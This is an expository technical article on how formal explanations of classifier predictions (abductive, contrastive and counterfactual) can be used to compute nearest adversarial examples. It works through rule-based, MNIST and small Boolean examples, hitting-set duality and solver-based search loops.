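# Computing adversarial examples from formal explanations, compared with gradient and search attacks

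## Adversarial examples, formal explanations and solvers

An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that a machine-learning model assigns to a different class. A formal explanation of a prediction is a set of feature values that provably forces that prediction, whatever values the remaining features take. Researchers developed adversarial examples to expose weaknesses in models and formal explanations to account for their decisions, but both concern where a model's output can change and where it cannot. A program that computes formal explanations can therefore also compute adversarial examples. It offers guarantees that the better-known attacks, which follow gradients or try modified inputs, do not give, but it usually takes longer to run.

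### Classifiers, instances and distances

A classifier κ takes an input x described by m features and returns its class κ(x), which is one of a finite set of classes. Each feature has a domain, the set of values it can take, which may be numbers, yes and no, or unordered categories. The feature space is the set of all combinations of these values. An instance is a particular input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) together with the class c = κ(v) that the classifier assigns to it.

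A literal is a statement that one feature has one value. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses a textbook problem in which ten features of a restaurant visit determine whether a customer should wait for a table. One instance describes a hungry customer at a French restaurant with some patrons, high prices and a wait of at most ten minutes, and its class is "yes". The instance consists of ten literals, including "price = $$$". A smaller set of literals covers a region of feature space. For example, "price = $$$" and "type = French" together cover every visit with those two values, whatever the other eight features are.

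To say that one input is close to another requires a distance. Four are common, and Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the formulas. L0 counts the features on which x and v differ. The other three belong to one family,

Lₚ(x, v) = (Σ |xᵢ − vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where p = 1 gives the sum of the changes, p = 2 gives the ordinary Euclidean length, and letting p grow without limit gives L-infinity, the largest single change. Take v = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and two other inputs, a = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and b = (0.2, 0.5, 0.35).

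| Distance | What it measures | From v to a | From v to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.55 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | 0.55 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.55 |

If a and b both belong to a different class from v, then b is the closer adversarial example in L0 and L1, and a is the closer one in L2 and L-infinity. So a claim that a method finds smaller perturbations means little unless we know which distance it uses. Attacks on images often use L2 or L-infinity, which favour many faint changes over a few strong ones. For unordered categories, such as the type of restaurant, only L0 makes immediate sense, because there is no numerical distance between French and Thai.

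### Two ways to ask for an adversarial example

The search for an adversarial example can take the form of an optimisation problem, which asks for the closest input with another class:

minimise d(x, v) subject to κ(x) ≠ c.

It can also take the form of a yes-or-no question with a fixed limit ε on the distance:

is there an x with d(x, v) ≤ ε and κ(x) ≠ c?

When the answer is no, the classifier is locally robust at v, meaning that no change of size ε or less alters the class. Knowing the minimum distance is enough to answer the yes-or-no question for any ε, so the optimisation problem is at least as hard. Conversely, repeatedly answering the yes-or-no question with different limits gives increasingly close estimates of the minimum.

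Izza and Marques-Silva give an example that can be checked by hand, using a classifier with one feature learned from five points. It returns class 1 when 0.93198992·x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0 and class 0 otherwise, so the instance x = 0.7 gets class 1. The formula changes sign near x = 0.6946, so moving the input by 0.006 is enough to change the class. Judging robustness from the training data alone can badly overstate it, since the nearest training point of class 0 is at x = 0.4, a distance of 0.3.

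The boundary point belongs to class 1, so there is no closest input of class 0, only inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing real-valued features into intervals beforehand.

### What makes an explanation formal

Most popular explanation tools estimate which features mattered. A saliency map shades an image to show which parts seem to have influenced the output. LIME samples inputs and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. Neither gives any guarantee, as Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. The survey mentions an explanation that was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one, so it could not tell the applicant why the loan was declined. A formal explanation follows logically from the classifier, so it holds for all inputs that match it, including those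 never sampled.

Formal explanations of a single instance come in two kinds. An abductive explanation answers the question of why the classifier returned c. It is a set X of features that, kept at their values in v, guarantee the class:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c.

A contrastive explanation answers the question of what would have to change. It is a set Y of features that, when free to change while the rest stay fixed, can produce another class:

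∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

Any input x that makes the contrastive formula true is a witness. Both kinds of explanation must also be subset-minimal, which means that removing any feature from the set makes the formula false. Without this condition, the set of all features would count as an abductive explanation of every prediction. A set that satisfies either formula still satisfies it when features are added, so to check minimality it is enough to try removing the features one at a time.

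*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the definitions with a classifier over three binary features that returns 1 if (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ holds, and 0 otherwise. The instance (1, 0, 0) has class 0. Its only abductive explanation is {2, 3}. When x₂ and x₃ are both 0, the class is 0 whatever the value of x₁. Its two contrastive explanations are {2}, with the witness (1, 1, 0), and {3}, with the witness (1, 0, 1). Each witness is an adversarial example at L0 distance 1.

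A subset-minimal contrastive explanation is not always the smallest one. For the instance (0, 0, 0), which also has class 0, both {3} and {1, 2} are contrastive explanations. The set {1, 2} is subset-minimal because changing both x₁ and x₂ changes the class, while changing either alone does not, yet it is twice the size of {3}. A method that stops at the first subset-minimal set it reaches may therefore return an adversarial example that changes more features than necessary.

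A proposed abductive explanation X fails exactly when some input agrees with v on the features in X but has another class, and that input is a candidate adversarial example. Izza and Marques-Silva state that a set of k features whose change can alter the class corresponds to an adversarial example at L0 distance k. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also relates explanations to adversarial examples, specifically for L0.

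The correspondence is looser for the other distances, since a witness that changes a single feature may move it from one end of its domain to the other. Adding the condition d(x, v) ≤ ε to both formulas addresses this by restricting them to inputs near the instance. *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining neural networks, works with such distance-restricted explanations. Restricting the distance weakens the guarantee, because an abductive explanation then covers only inputs within ε of the instance.

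### Solvers, soundness and completeness

Checking these formulas by running the model on every input is infeasible, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions. A solver is a program that takes a description of the model and conditions on the input, decides whether any input meeting the conditions gets another class, and returns one if so. It uses the model's structure to rule out huge regions of feature space at once. SAT solvers do this for formulas whose variables are true or false. SMT solvers add theories such as arithmetic, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers handle linear inequalities over whole and real numbers. Marques-Silva stresses that all of them are exact given enough time.

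Solvers can take a long time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which a tool can prove that a property holds, produce an input that violates it, or end without an answer because it runs out of time, crashes or cannot decide. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and none for a missing answer, and they subtract 150 for a wrong one. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

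A method for finding adversarial examples is sound if every adversarial example it reports is real, and complete if it reports one whenever one exists. A gradient-based attack is sound as long as someone runs its result through the model to confirm the class. It is not complete, so failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. An exact solver is both sound and complete if it has unlimited time.

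The verification literature applies the words "sound" and "complete" to claims of robustness rather than to adversarial examples, which causes much confusion. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier says it is, and complete if the verifier recognises every case of robustness. A sound verifier therefore never overlooks an adversarial example, which for an attack would be called completeness. The paper also counts heuristic attacks as complete verifiers, because an attack that answers "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example will always give that answer when none exists.

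Deciding whether an input with another class exists is NP-hard for neural networks, because a network can encode a logical formula so that such an input exists exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast method for all networks would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results, which vary by type of model: the problem is also NP-hard for models that add up many decision trees, but solvable in polynomial time for a single decision tree. These results describe the worst case, and Marques-Silva objects to concluding from them that the problem is intractable in practice, since solvers routinely handle very large instances of problems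 that are hard in theory.

### Counterfactual explanations and the true label

The same computation can also find counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation identifies the closest alternative input that would have led to a different decision. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) describes a loan applicant whom a bank's automated system has rejected. One counterfactual explanation is that the system would have accepted her with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She would be using an adversarial example if she got the loan by claiming two more pets than she owns.

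Although some researchers have concluded that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ only in name, Freiesleben argues that they differ mainly in their relation to the true label. This is the class that an input ought to have, usually by human judgement. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly and often should be. A classifier that never errs would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since a 3 can always be changed into a similar-looking 9.

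Another difference is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. A more distant counterfactual may contain changes that played no part in the decision but will look like causes to the reader.

Both fields look for an x that keeps d(x, v) small and changes κ(x) to another class, and the true label is not part of that problem. For images, the model often misclassifies the resulting x. Freiesleben attributes this to the training data filling only a tiny part of a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The closest input with another class is then probably unlike the training data, and the model extrapolates badly there. This is less likely for tables with a few meaningful columns.

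Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva also leave the true label out of their definition, as does most work on formal explanations. They define an adversarial example as a nearby input to which the model assigns a different class. This is too broad by Freiesleben's standard. In the three-feature example, the formula defines the true class, so class 1 is correct for (1, 1, 0). A solver guarantees that the class changes, but only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether the new class is a mistake. If ε is small enough, though, one can often presume that the right answer has stayed the same.

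The idea of computing adversarial examples from formal explanations dates from 2019, when Ignatiev and colleagues gave a theoretical basis for a connection between the two that others had observed only in experiments. They proved that if one set of literals forces a class and another rules it out, the two sets must contradict each other on at least one feature. They used this result to compute adversarial examples from explanations.

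## From a set of explanations to an adversarial input

The 2019 theorem concerns whole classes, not single instances. An absolute explanation of a class is a subset-minimal set of literals that forces the classifier to return that class, whatever values the other features take. A counterexample to a class is a subset-minimal set of literals that forces the classifier to return some other class. A counterexample usually covers a region of feature space rather than a single input.

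### Five rules for a restaurant

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate both notions with five rules that an off-the-shelf tool had learned for the restaurant problem. The rules use only four of the ten features: whether it is a weekend, how many patrons there are (none, some or full), the price ($, $$ or $$$) and the estimated wait in minutes (0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or over 60).

| Rule | Condition | Class |
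|---|---|---|
| R1 | patrons = some, wait not over 60 | yes |
| R2 | weekend, price not $$$, wait not over 60 | yes |
| R3 | weekday, patrons not some | no |
| R4 | wait over 60 | no |
| R5 | patrons not some, price = $$$ | no |

A list of unordered rules does not always define a classifier. As Marques-Silva points out, two rules may give the same input different classes, or no rule may apply to it. These five rules have neither fault. The class is "yes" exactly when the wait is at most an hour and either there are some patrons or it is a weekend with a price below $$$. R3, R4 and R5 cover exactly the remaining visits.

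The conditions of R1 and R2 are the two absolute explanations of "yes", called here the patrons explanation and the weekend explanation. The conditions of R3, R4 and R5 are the three counterexamples to "yes". All five sets of conditions are subset-minimal. For instance, without its condition on the wait, the patrons explanation would also match a visit that has a 90-minute wait and belongs to class "no".

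### Why every explanation breaks every counterexample

Two literals contradict each other if they give the same feature incompatible values. One set of literals breaks another if one of its literals contradicts a literal in the other. The patrons explanation breaks the condition of R5, because one requires some patrons and the other rules out that value. Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper states that every explanation of a class and every counterexample to that class break each other.

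The proof is short. Let E be an explanation of class c and C a counterexample to it, and write E(x) for "x matches every literal in E". By definition,

E(x) → κ(x) = c and C(x) → κ(x) ≠ c.

The second implication also means that κ(x) = c → ¬C(x). Combining this with the first gives E(x) → ¬C(x), so no input matches both sets. But if E and C contained no contradictory literals, an input with the values in E and C, and any values for the other features, would match both. So some literal in E must contradict one in C. Contradiction is symmetric, which gives the other half of the theorem.

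The argument assumes that the classifier returns exactly one class for each input, as Ignatiev and colleagues state. It also assumes that every combination of feature values counts as an input, and the last construction fails without this. If we excluded empty restaurants with a wait of over an hour as impossible, for example, no input could satisfy both "patrons = none" and "wait over 60", even though the two conditions concern different features.

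The 2019 definition requires a counterexample to force one particular other class, but the proof only uses the fact that the counterexample rules out the original class. This difference matters when there are more than two classes. Suppose a classifier returns a when x₁ = 0, and otherwise returns b or c depending on x₂. The literal x₁ = 1 rules out a without deciding between b and c, so it is a counterexample to a under the looser definition. Under the stricter 2019 definition, a value for x₂ is also needed. The theorem holds for both definitions, but the looser one is more convenient for computation because it makes the converse true as well.

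Conversely, a set of literals that breaks every explanation of c rules out c. Suppose some input x matches such a set S but still has class c. All the literals of x together force c, and removing the superfluous ones leaves an explanation that x matches. But S breaks that explanation, so x cannot match both. The counterexamples are therefore exactly the consistent, subset-minimal sets that break every explanation.

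We can therefore compute counterexamples by negating one literal from each explanation. The patrons explanation has two literals and the weekend explanation has three, so there are six combinations. Four of them contain "wait over 60", which breaks both explanations by itself, so they reduce to that literal alone. The resulting counterexamples are "wait over 60", "weekday, patrons not some" and "patrons not some, price = $$$", which are the conditions of R4, R3 and R5 respectively.

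### The nearest adversarial example

Any counterexample to a class c can be turned into an adversarial example for an instance v of class c by setting the features it leaves out to their values in v. The completed input matches the counterexample, so its class is not c. The distance from v to a counterexample is the distance from v to the nearest input that matches it. By Theorem 2, completing the counterexample closest to v in this way gives the closest adversarial example.

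Ignatiev and colleagues only sketch the proof. They explain how to complete a counterexample but not why no closer adversarial example can exist elsewhere. The missing step is as follows. Let x be any adversarial example. Its literals together force a class other than c, so removing the superfluous ones leaves a counterexample C. Complete C with the values of v and call the result x′. On the features in C, x′ agrees with x. On all the others it agrees with v, so the change there is zero. Hence

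|x′ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ |xᵢ − vᵢ| for every feature i,

and x′ is at least as close to v as x is. Whatever adversarial example one starts from, some completed counterexample does as well or better.

The last step works for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity because none of them grows when a feature returns to its original value. Some other distances can grow, such as one that accounts for correlations. It may be smaller when two features rise together than when only one does, so copying one feature's value from v can move the input further from v.

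A weekend visit with some patrons, a price of $ and a wait of 0–10 minutes has class "yes". Moving a feature to a neighbouring value counts as one step, and so does switching from weekend to weekday.

| Counterexample | Changes to the instance | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait over 60 | wait by 3 steps | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| weekday, patrons not some | weekend by 1, patrons by 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
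| patrons not some, price = $$$ | patrons by 1, price by 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.24 | 2 |

Lengthening the wait gives the nearest adversarial example in L0. In the other three distances, moving the visit to a weekday and changing the number of patrons gives a nearer one. These results depend on how steps are counted, which is a convention. If a step in the wait counted for half as much, lengthening the wait would have an L1 distance of 1.5 and give the nearest example in L1 as well.

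An explanation of the current class is a set of feature values that forces that class, so changing only the other features never changes the class. An adversarial example must therefore break every explanation of that class that the input matches. The weekend visit above matches both explanations of "yes". If the restaurant fills up, the patrons explanation no longer applies, but the weekend explanation still does, so the class remains "yes".

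The French dinner from the previous section is easier to change. It falls on a weekday and costs $$$, so it already contradicts the weekend explanation twice. Only the patrons explanation is left to break, and changing the number of patrons does that at distance 1. The two visits have the same explanations and counterexamples and differ only in the distances, so someone who has listed the counterexamples to a class once can reuse them for every instance of that class.

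A counterexample close to an instance typically shares most of its literals with that instance. In 2026 experiments on counterfactual explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues used tree ensembles trained on 21 tabular datasets and computed sets of literals that guaranteed another class near a given instance. The sets contained 10.2 features on average, and only about two of those differed from the instance's values. The other eight had to stay unchanged for the guarantee to hold.

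### Literals that cover several values

The restaurant rules use negated literals, which can stand for more than one value. "Patrons not some" means none or full, and "wait not over 60" covers three values. A strict literal fixes a single value. With strict literals, the patrons explanation splits into three, one for each permitted wait, and the weekend explanation splits into six, because it also permits two prices. The three counterexamples become five. The nearest adversarial example stays the same, but there are 14 explanations and counterexamples to find instead of five.

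Negated literals belong to a more general kind that restricts a feature to a set of values. Marques-Silva notes that researchers have used such literals to explain decision trees, but keeps to single values for simplicity. That makes it easy to miss a set, as an example from the same survey shows. An ordered list of rules decides whether an animal is a dolphin:

- If it has gills, it is not a dolphin.
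- Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is.
- Otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not.
- Otherwise, it is.

The survey gives two explanations of "not a dolphin": {gills} and {few teeth, length = 4}. It lists two counterexamples, {no gills, many teeth} and {no gills, length = 3}. It omits a third, {no gills, length = 5}, which also forces the prediction "dolphin", since length can be 5.

The omission would matter in a search for adversarial examples. An animal with gills, few teeth and a length of 5 becomes a dolphin if only its gills are removed, which is an L0 distance of 1. With only the two listed counterexamples, the nearest adversarial example would seem to require two changes. Theorem 2 guarantees the minimum only if the list contains the nearest counterexample. A literal "length not 4" would have covered both cases.

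### Listing the sets

Breaking every explanation in a collection is a variant of finding a hitting set, which is a set that shares at least one element with each set in a collection. Raymond Reiter used hitting sets in a 1987 theory of diagnosis for systems that do not behave as designed. A conflict is a subset-minimal set of components that cannot all be working, given the observed behaviour. A diagnosis is a subset-minimal set of components whose failure would account for that behaviour. Suppose components 1 and 2 cannot both be working, and components 2 and 3 cannot both be working. Then either 2 has failed, or 1 and 3 both have. The diagnoses {2} and {1, 3} are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

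The same scheme applies to a classifier if the components are the features of one instance, a feature "works" as long as it keeps its value, and the observation is that the class has changed. The conflicts are then the abductive explanations, and the diagnoses are the contrastive ones. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) derives the duality for a single instance directly from Reiter's theorem. The 2019 result generalises Reiter's theorem differently. Its sets are not tied to a single instance and may give the same feature different values, so hitting a set means contradicting one of its literals rather than sharing one.

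The 2019 paper also gives an algorithm based on this duality. As printed, it lists all the explanations of a class, but Ignatiev and colleagues note that changing the formulas in two lines makes it list the counterexamples instead. Since adversarial examples come from counterexamples, that is the version to follow here:

1. Find a smallest set of literals that breaks every explanation found so far. At the start there are none, so the set is empty.
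2. Ask the solver whether this set rules out class c.
3. If it does, record it as a counterexample and exclude it and its supersets from then on.
4. If it does not, the solver returns an input that matches the set and has class c. Drop the literals of this input one at a time, asking the solver each time whether the rest still force c, and restore any literal that turns out to be necessary. What remains is a new explanation.
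5. Repeat until no other set breaks all the explanations.

A set that passes the check in step 2 is already minimal. If a proper subset also ruled out c, that subset would break all the explanations too, by Theorem 1, and step 1 would have chosen it first.

On the restaurant rules, the algorithm starts with the empty set, which does not rule out "yes". Suppose the solver returns an input that reduces to the patrons explanation. One smallest way to break that explanation is "patrons not some". This does not rule out "yes" either, because a cheap weekend visit with a short wait still gets "yes", and that visit reduces to the weekend explanation. The next three candidates, "wait over 60" and then the two pairs that contain "patrons not some", all rule out "yes". No candidates remain after these five rounds, which have produced two explanations and three counterexamples.

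Other fields also use this kind of loop. *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (2011) describes the general form, which is to propose a candidate, check it, and refine it with a set that it failed to hit. One of its examples is the search for a small group of vertices that touches every cycle in a graph. The graph may have exponentially many cycles, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them all, because a polynomial-time check finds a cycle that the current candidate misses. For a neural network, the check is NP-hard, and step 4 repeats it for every feature, up to 784 times for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

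### Stopping before the list is complete

Anyone who only wants the nearest adversarial example for one instance can stop much earlier. Every adversarial example contains a counterexample, and by Theorem 1 that counterexample breaks every explanation of c. So every adversarial example breaks, in particular, the explanations found so far. If L is any list of explanations of c, then

min {d(x, v) : x breaks every E in L} ≤ min {d(x, v) : κ(x) ≠ c}.

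The left-hand side is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and it never decreases as L grows. If the input that attains this bound has a different class, the two sides are equal and that input is a nearest adversarial example.

This leads to a simple search. It finds the input closest to v that breaks every explanation in L, then runs the classifier on it. If the class has changed, the search stops. Otherwise, the input matches some explanation of c that is not yet in L, since it breaks all the ones already there. The solver extracts that explanation by dropping literals as before, and the search adds it to L and repeats. Testing a candidate takes one run of the model because the candidate is a complete input and not a region, so the solver is needed only to extract explanations.

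The weekend visit from the earlier example has class "yes", and we measure distance from it in L1. The solver might first reduce it to the patrons explanation. The smallest change that breaks this explanation moves the number of patrons by one step, which gives a lower bound of 1. The changed visit still has class "yes" and yields the weekend explanation. A weekday visit with a different number of patrons breaks both explanations at distance 2, and any other choice that breaks both is at distance 3, so the bound rises to 2. This second candidate has class "no", so the minimum distance is 2. The search finds this minimum without listing all three counterexamples or establishing that there are only two explanations.

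Finding the cheapest break is an optimisation problem that a MILP solver can handle. Let z(i, u) be 1 if feature i takes the value u and 0 otherwise. For L1 the problem is to

minimise Σᵢ Σᵤ |u − vᵢ| · z(i, u),

where each feature takes exactly one value and, for each explanation in L, at least one chosen value contradicts it. For L0, the factor |u − vᵢ| becomes 1 whenever u differs from vᵢ, and for L2 it becomes the square. Work on explaining logic puzzles and similar problems uses the same technique: *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) computes hitting sets of least total cost by integer programming.

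*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a version of this search for L0 and a single instance. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of features that can be changed, within a distance ε, to alter the class. It keeps a list of the instance's abductive explanations and computes a smallest set that contains at least one feature from each. If freeing those features allows another class, the set is the smallest possible. If not, the features that stayed fixed contain a new abductive explanation, which the algorithm adds to the list.

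However, Izza and Marques-Silva do not recommend this as the fastest way. When a model has a suitable logical encoding, they prefer to use a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the compulsory conditions and as many optional ones as it can. The compulsory conditions require an input within ε that the model assigns to another class, and each optional condition is that one feature keeps its value.

The same kind of search is more often used in the opposite direction, with adversarial inputs helping to find a smallest explanation. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) tries smallest hitting sets as candidates and stops at the first one that forces the class. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) does this for text and assigns a cost to the words. Its loop collects perturbations that change the class and looks for the lowest-cost set of words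 that hits them all. The plain loop did not finish in reasonable time on harder inputs, so the method adds an attack that changes only a few words at a time. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) states the principle for decision trees: a minimum-cost hitting set of all the explanations of one kind is a smallest explanation of the other.

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) gets a lower bound without any explanations by applying binary search to the yes-or-no question from the previous section. Each "no" at a limit δ proves that the nearest input with another class is further away than δ. This bound holds for one instance only. An absolute explanation still holds for the next instance of the same class, so a search there can begin with a longer list and a higher bound.

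Each candidate is a new input, because the explanation extracted from each earlier candidate rules that candidate out. No candidate lies further from v than the nearest adversarial example, so the number of rounds is at most the number of inputs within that distance. For 784 black-and-white pixels and a nearest adversarial example two pixels away, that is 307,721 inputs, counting the original. In the worst case, the search is no better than running the model on all inputs in order of distance. It does better whenever an explanation is short, because a short explanation rules out many candidates at once.

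### An experiment with handwritten digits

The 2019 paper tests the duality on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ignatiev and colleagues trained neural networks to tell a 5 from a 6 and made every pixel either black or white. Because a whole image has too many explanations and counterexamples to list, they allowed only the pixels in a small patch to vary. The patch had 20 pixels in the image of a 5 and 7 pixels in the image of a 6. They chose patches whose pixels they expected to be crucial.

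The algorithm found 20 explanations for the image of the 5 and 7 for the image of the 6, each consisting of one pixel. Each image had a single counterexample. The counterexample for the 5 makes all 20 pixels white, and the network labels the result a 6. The one for the 6 makes all 7 pixels black, and the network labels the result a 5.

The single counterexample follows from Theorem 1. One black pixel anywhere in the 20-pixel patch is enough for the network to output 5, so each black pixel is an explanation by itself. A counterexample has to break all 20 explanations, which means reversing all 20 pixels. Of the 1,048,576 ways to colour the patch, only the one with no black pixels gives a 6.

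The test was so small that running the network on a million images, or on 128 for the smaller patch, would have given the same answer without a solver. The adversarial examples are the nearest ones only among images that differ from the original just inside the patch, and changing fewer pixels elsewhere might also have changed the class. Ignatiev and colleagues ran no attack for comparison and reported no running times, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but gives no evidence that the method competes with gradient-based or search-based attacks.

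The paper's reviewers expressed similar doubts in their published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). One called the MNIST example "toyish" and would have preferred data with fewer dimensions and more categorical features. Another liked the theory but worried that the algorithm could need as many computations as there are points in feature space. Both still leaned towards acceptance or supported it.

### Why complete lists are rarely feasible

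The number of sets is the main obstacle. For example, a classifier might have 40 binary features in 20 pairs and return "yes" if both features in at least one pair are 1. It has 20 explanations, one for each pair. A counterexample has to set one feature to 0 in every pair, with two choices each time, so there are 2²⁰ counterexamples, or more than a million. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) explains that, in general, whenever the explanations of one kind have no features in common, the number of the other kind is exponential. The search with a lower bound still tries at most 21 candidates in this example, counting the instance itself, because every round adds one of the 20 explanations.

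There can be many adversarial inputs even at the minimum distance. In their 2026 tree-ensemble experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every input of another class at the smallest possible L0 distance from each instance. The median was 19, but one instance had 17,697. For 428 of the 3,755 instances, the list was still incomplete after five minutes. An attacker needs only one of these inputs, so most of the effort spent listing them would be wasted.

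Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, as are the solver's checks. They add that the algorithm lists exponentially many sets of both kinds in the worst case, but that this is uncommon in other applications of the technique. Their experiment was too small to show whether it is also uncommon for neural networks.

Continuous features cause a different problem. A literal such as x = 0.7 fixes a single real number, so any change breaks it. The one-feature classifier from the previous section returns class 1 from about 0.6946 upwards, so there would be infinitely many explanations, one for each number above the boundary. A lower bound based on any finite number of them would be practically zero, because an input can avoid finitely many points by moving an arbitrarily small distance. A literal that covers an interval solves this, because "x is at least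 0.6946" explains the whole class.

How well intervals work depends on the model. A tree ensemble compares each feature with a finite number of thresholds, and its output is constant between neighbouring thresholds, so dividing the features at those points loses no information. A neural network has no such natural divisions, so its predicted class can change inside any interval chosen in advance. If the solver considers only selected values, the guarantee covers only those values, and an adversarial example may lie between them.

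## Finding an adversarial input for one given instance

One contrastive explanation is enough to find an adversarial example for a single instance, because its witness is an adversarial example. There is no need to list the explanations or counterexamples of a class. A contrastive explanation specifies features but not their values, so continuous features no longer lead to infinitely many literals. The method described here makes about as many solver calls as the instance has features.

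### Fixing one feature at a time

The method starts with all features free to change and uses the solver to look for any input of another class. It then goes through the features in some order, fixes each one at its value in the instance, and checks whether the features that are still free can change the class. If they can, the feature stays fixed; otherwise, the method frees it permanently. Izza and Marques-Silva give this loop in their 2023 paper. The version below also keeps the latest witness w, as Ignatiev and colleagues do in their 2026 algorithm.

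```
Y ← all features
w ← any input with κ(w) ≠ c        (if there is none, stop)
for each feature i, in the chosen order:
    look for an x with κ(x) ≠ c that equals v outside Y \ {i}
    if the solver returns such an x:
        Y ← Y \ {i};  w ← x        (i stays fixed)
    otherwise:
        keep Y and w               (i stays free)
return Y and w
```

The three-feature classifier from the first section returns 1 if (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ holds. For the instance (1, 0, 0), which has class 0, a run might go as follows.

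| Feature to fix | Features left free | Solver's answer | Y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 1, 1) | {1, 2, 3} |
| 1 | 2, 3 | (1, 1, 1) | {2, 3} |
| 2 | 3 | (1, 0, 1) | {3} |
| 3 | none | no such input | {3} |

The loop returns the contrastive explanation {3} and the adversarial example (1, 0, 1). Reversing the order gives {2} and (1, 1, 0).

Throughout the loop, w has a different class from v and differs from v only on features in Y, so changing features in the final Y can change the class. The final Y is also subset-minimal. The loop keeps a feature i free only if the other features then in Y can't change the class without it. Y only shrinks afterwards, so the final Y without i can't change the class either. So w changes every feature in the final Y, because if it left one at its original value, the others would be enough. The L0 distance from v to w is therefore the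 size of the final Y.

Every input the solver returns is a real adversarial example, so one can stop the loop early and keep the latest. The only drawback is that the example may change more features than necessary.

### How many calls the loop needs

The loop makes one call at the start and one for each feature, or 785 calls for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. There are several ways to make fewer calls. For example, the first witness often leaves some features at their original values, and the loop can fix all of those at once. Izza and Marques-Silva did this in 2024 with networks that classify images, limiting how far each pixel could change. For handwritten digits, the loop still had to check 49 to 72 per cent of the pixels, depending on the network. For traffic signs, the method hardly helped because the first witness had changed 99 per cent of the pixels.

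The same paper replaces the one-by-one loop with a binary search. It lists the features and looks for the shortest initial stretch of the list that can change the class when free. The last feature of that stretch must belong to the explanation, because the class can't change when only the features before it are free. The search keeps this feature free, fixes everything after it and repeats the process on the features before it. Finding an explanation with k features takes on the order of k·log m calls, where m is the total number of features, which is fewer than the loop makes only if k is small. On one of the digit networks, the explanations averaged 186 pixels and the binary search averaged 1,235 calls, while the simple loop needs at most 785.

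The calls are also similar, since they use the same model and instance and differ only in which features are fixed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) makes this observation about the search for small sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction. In the loop above, each query searches inside the region where the solver last found a witness, so anything the solver has ruled out for that whole region stays ruled out. Storing these results can save the solver from repeating the work.

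In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) require a solver for loops of this kind to be sound and complete and to let the user fix chosen features. In the corresponding loop for abductive explanations, which starts with all features fixed and frees them one by one, they treat a timeout as if the solver had found an adversarial example, so the feature stays fixed. For contrastive explanations, the safe choice is to treat a timeout as if the solver had found none and leave the feature free. The final set may then contain superfluous features, but the witness is still real. The loop returns nothing only if the first call times out.

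### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

As in Reiter's theory of diagnosis, the contrastive explanations of an instance are exactly the subset-minimal hitting sets of its abductive explanations, and vice versa. Suppose the features in a set Y are free to vary and the rest are fixed. The class cannot change exactly when the fixed features force it, which means they include an abductive explanation that shares no feature with Y. So varying Y can change the class exactly when Y shares a feature with every abductive explanation. The contrastive explanations are the subset-minimal sets with this property. The same argument with the roles exchanged proves the reverse.

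Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) express both kinds of explanation in terms of inconsistent formulas. The literals of the instance contradict the statement "the class is not c". An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal group of these literals that contradicts the statement by itself, and a contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction. Logicians already had many algorithms for extracting and listing such groups, and these work here with minor changes.

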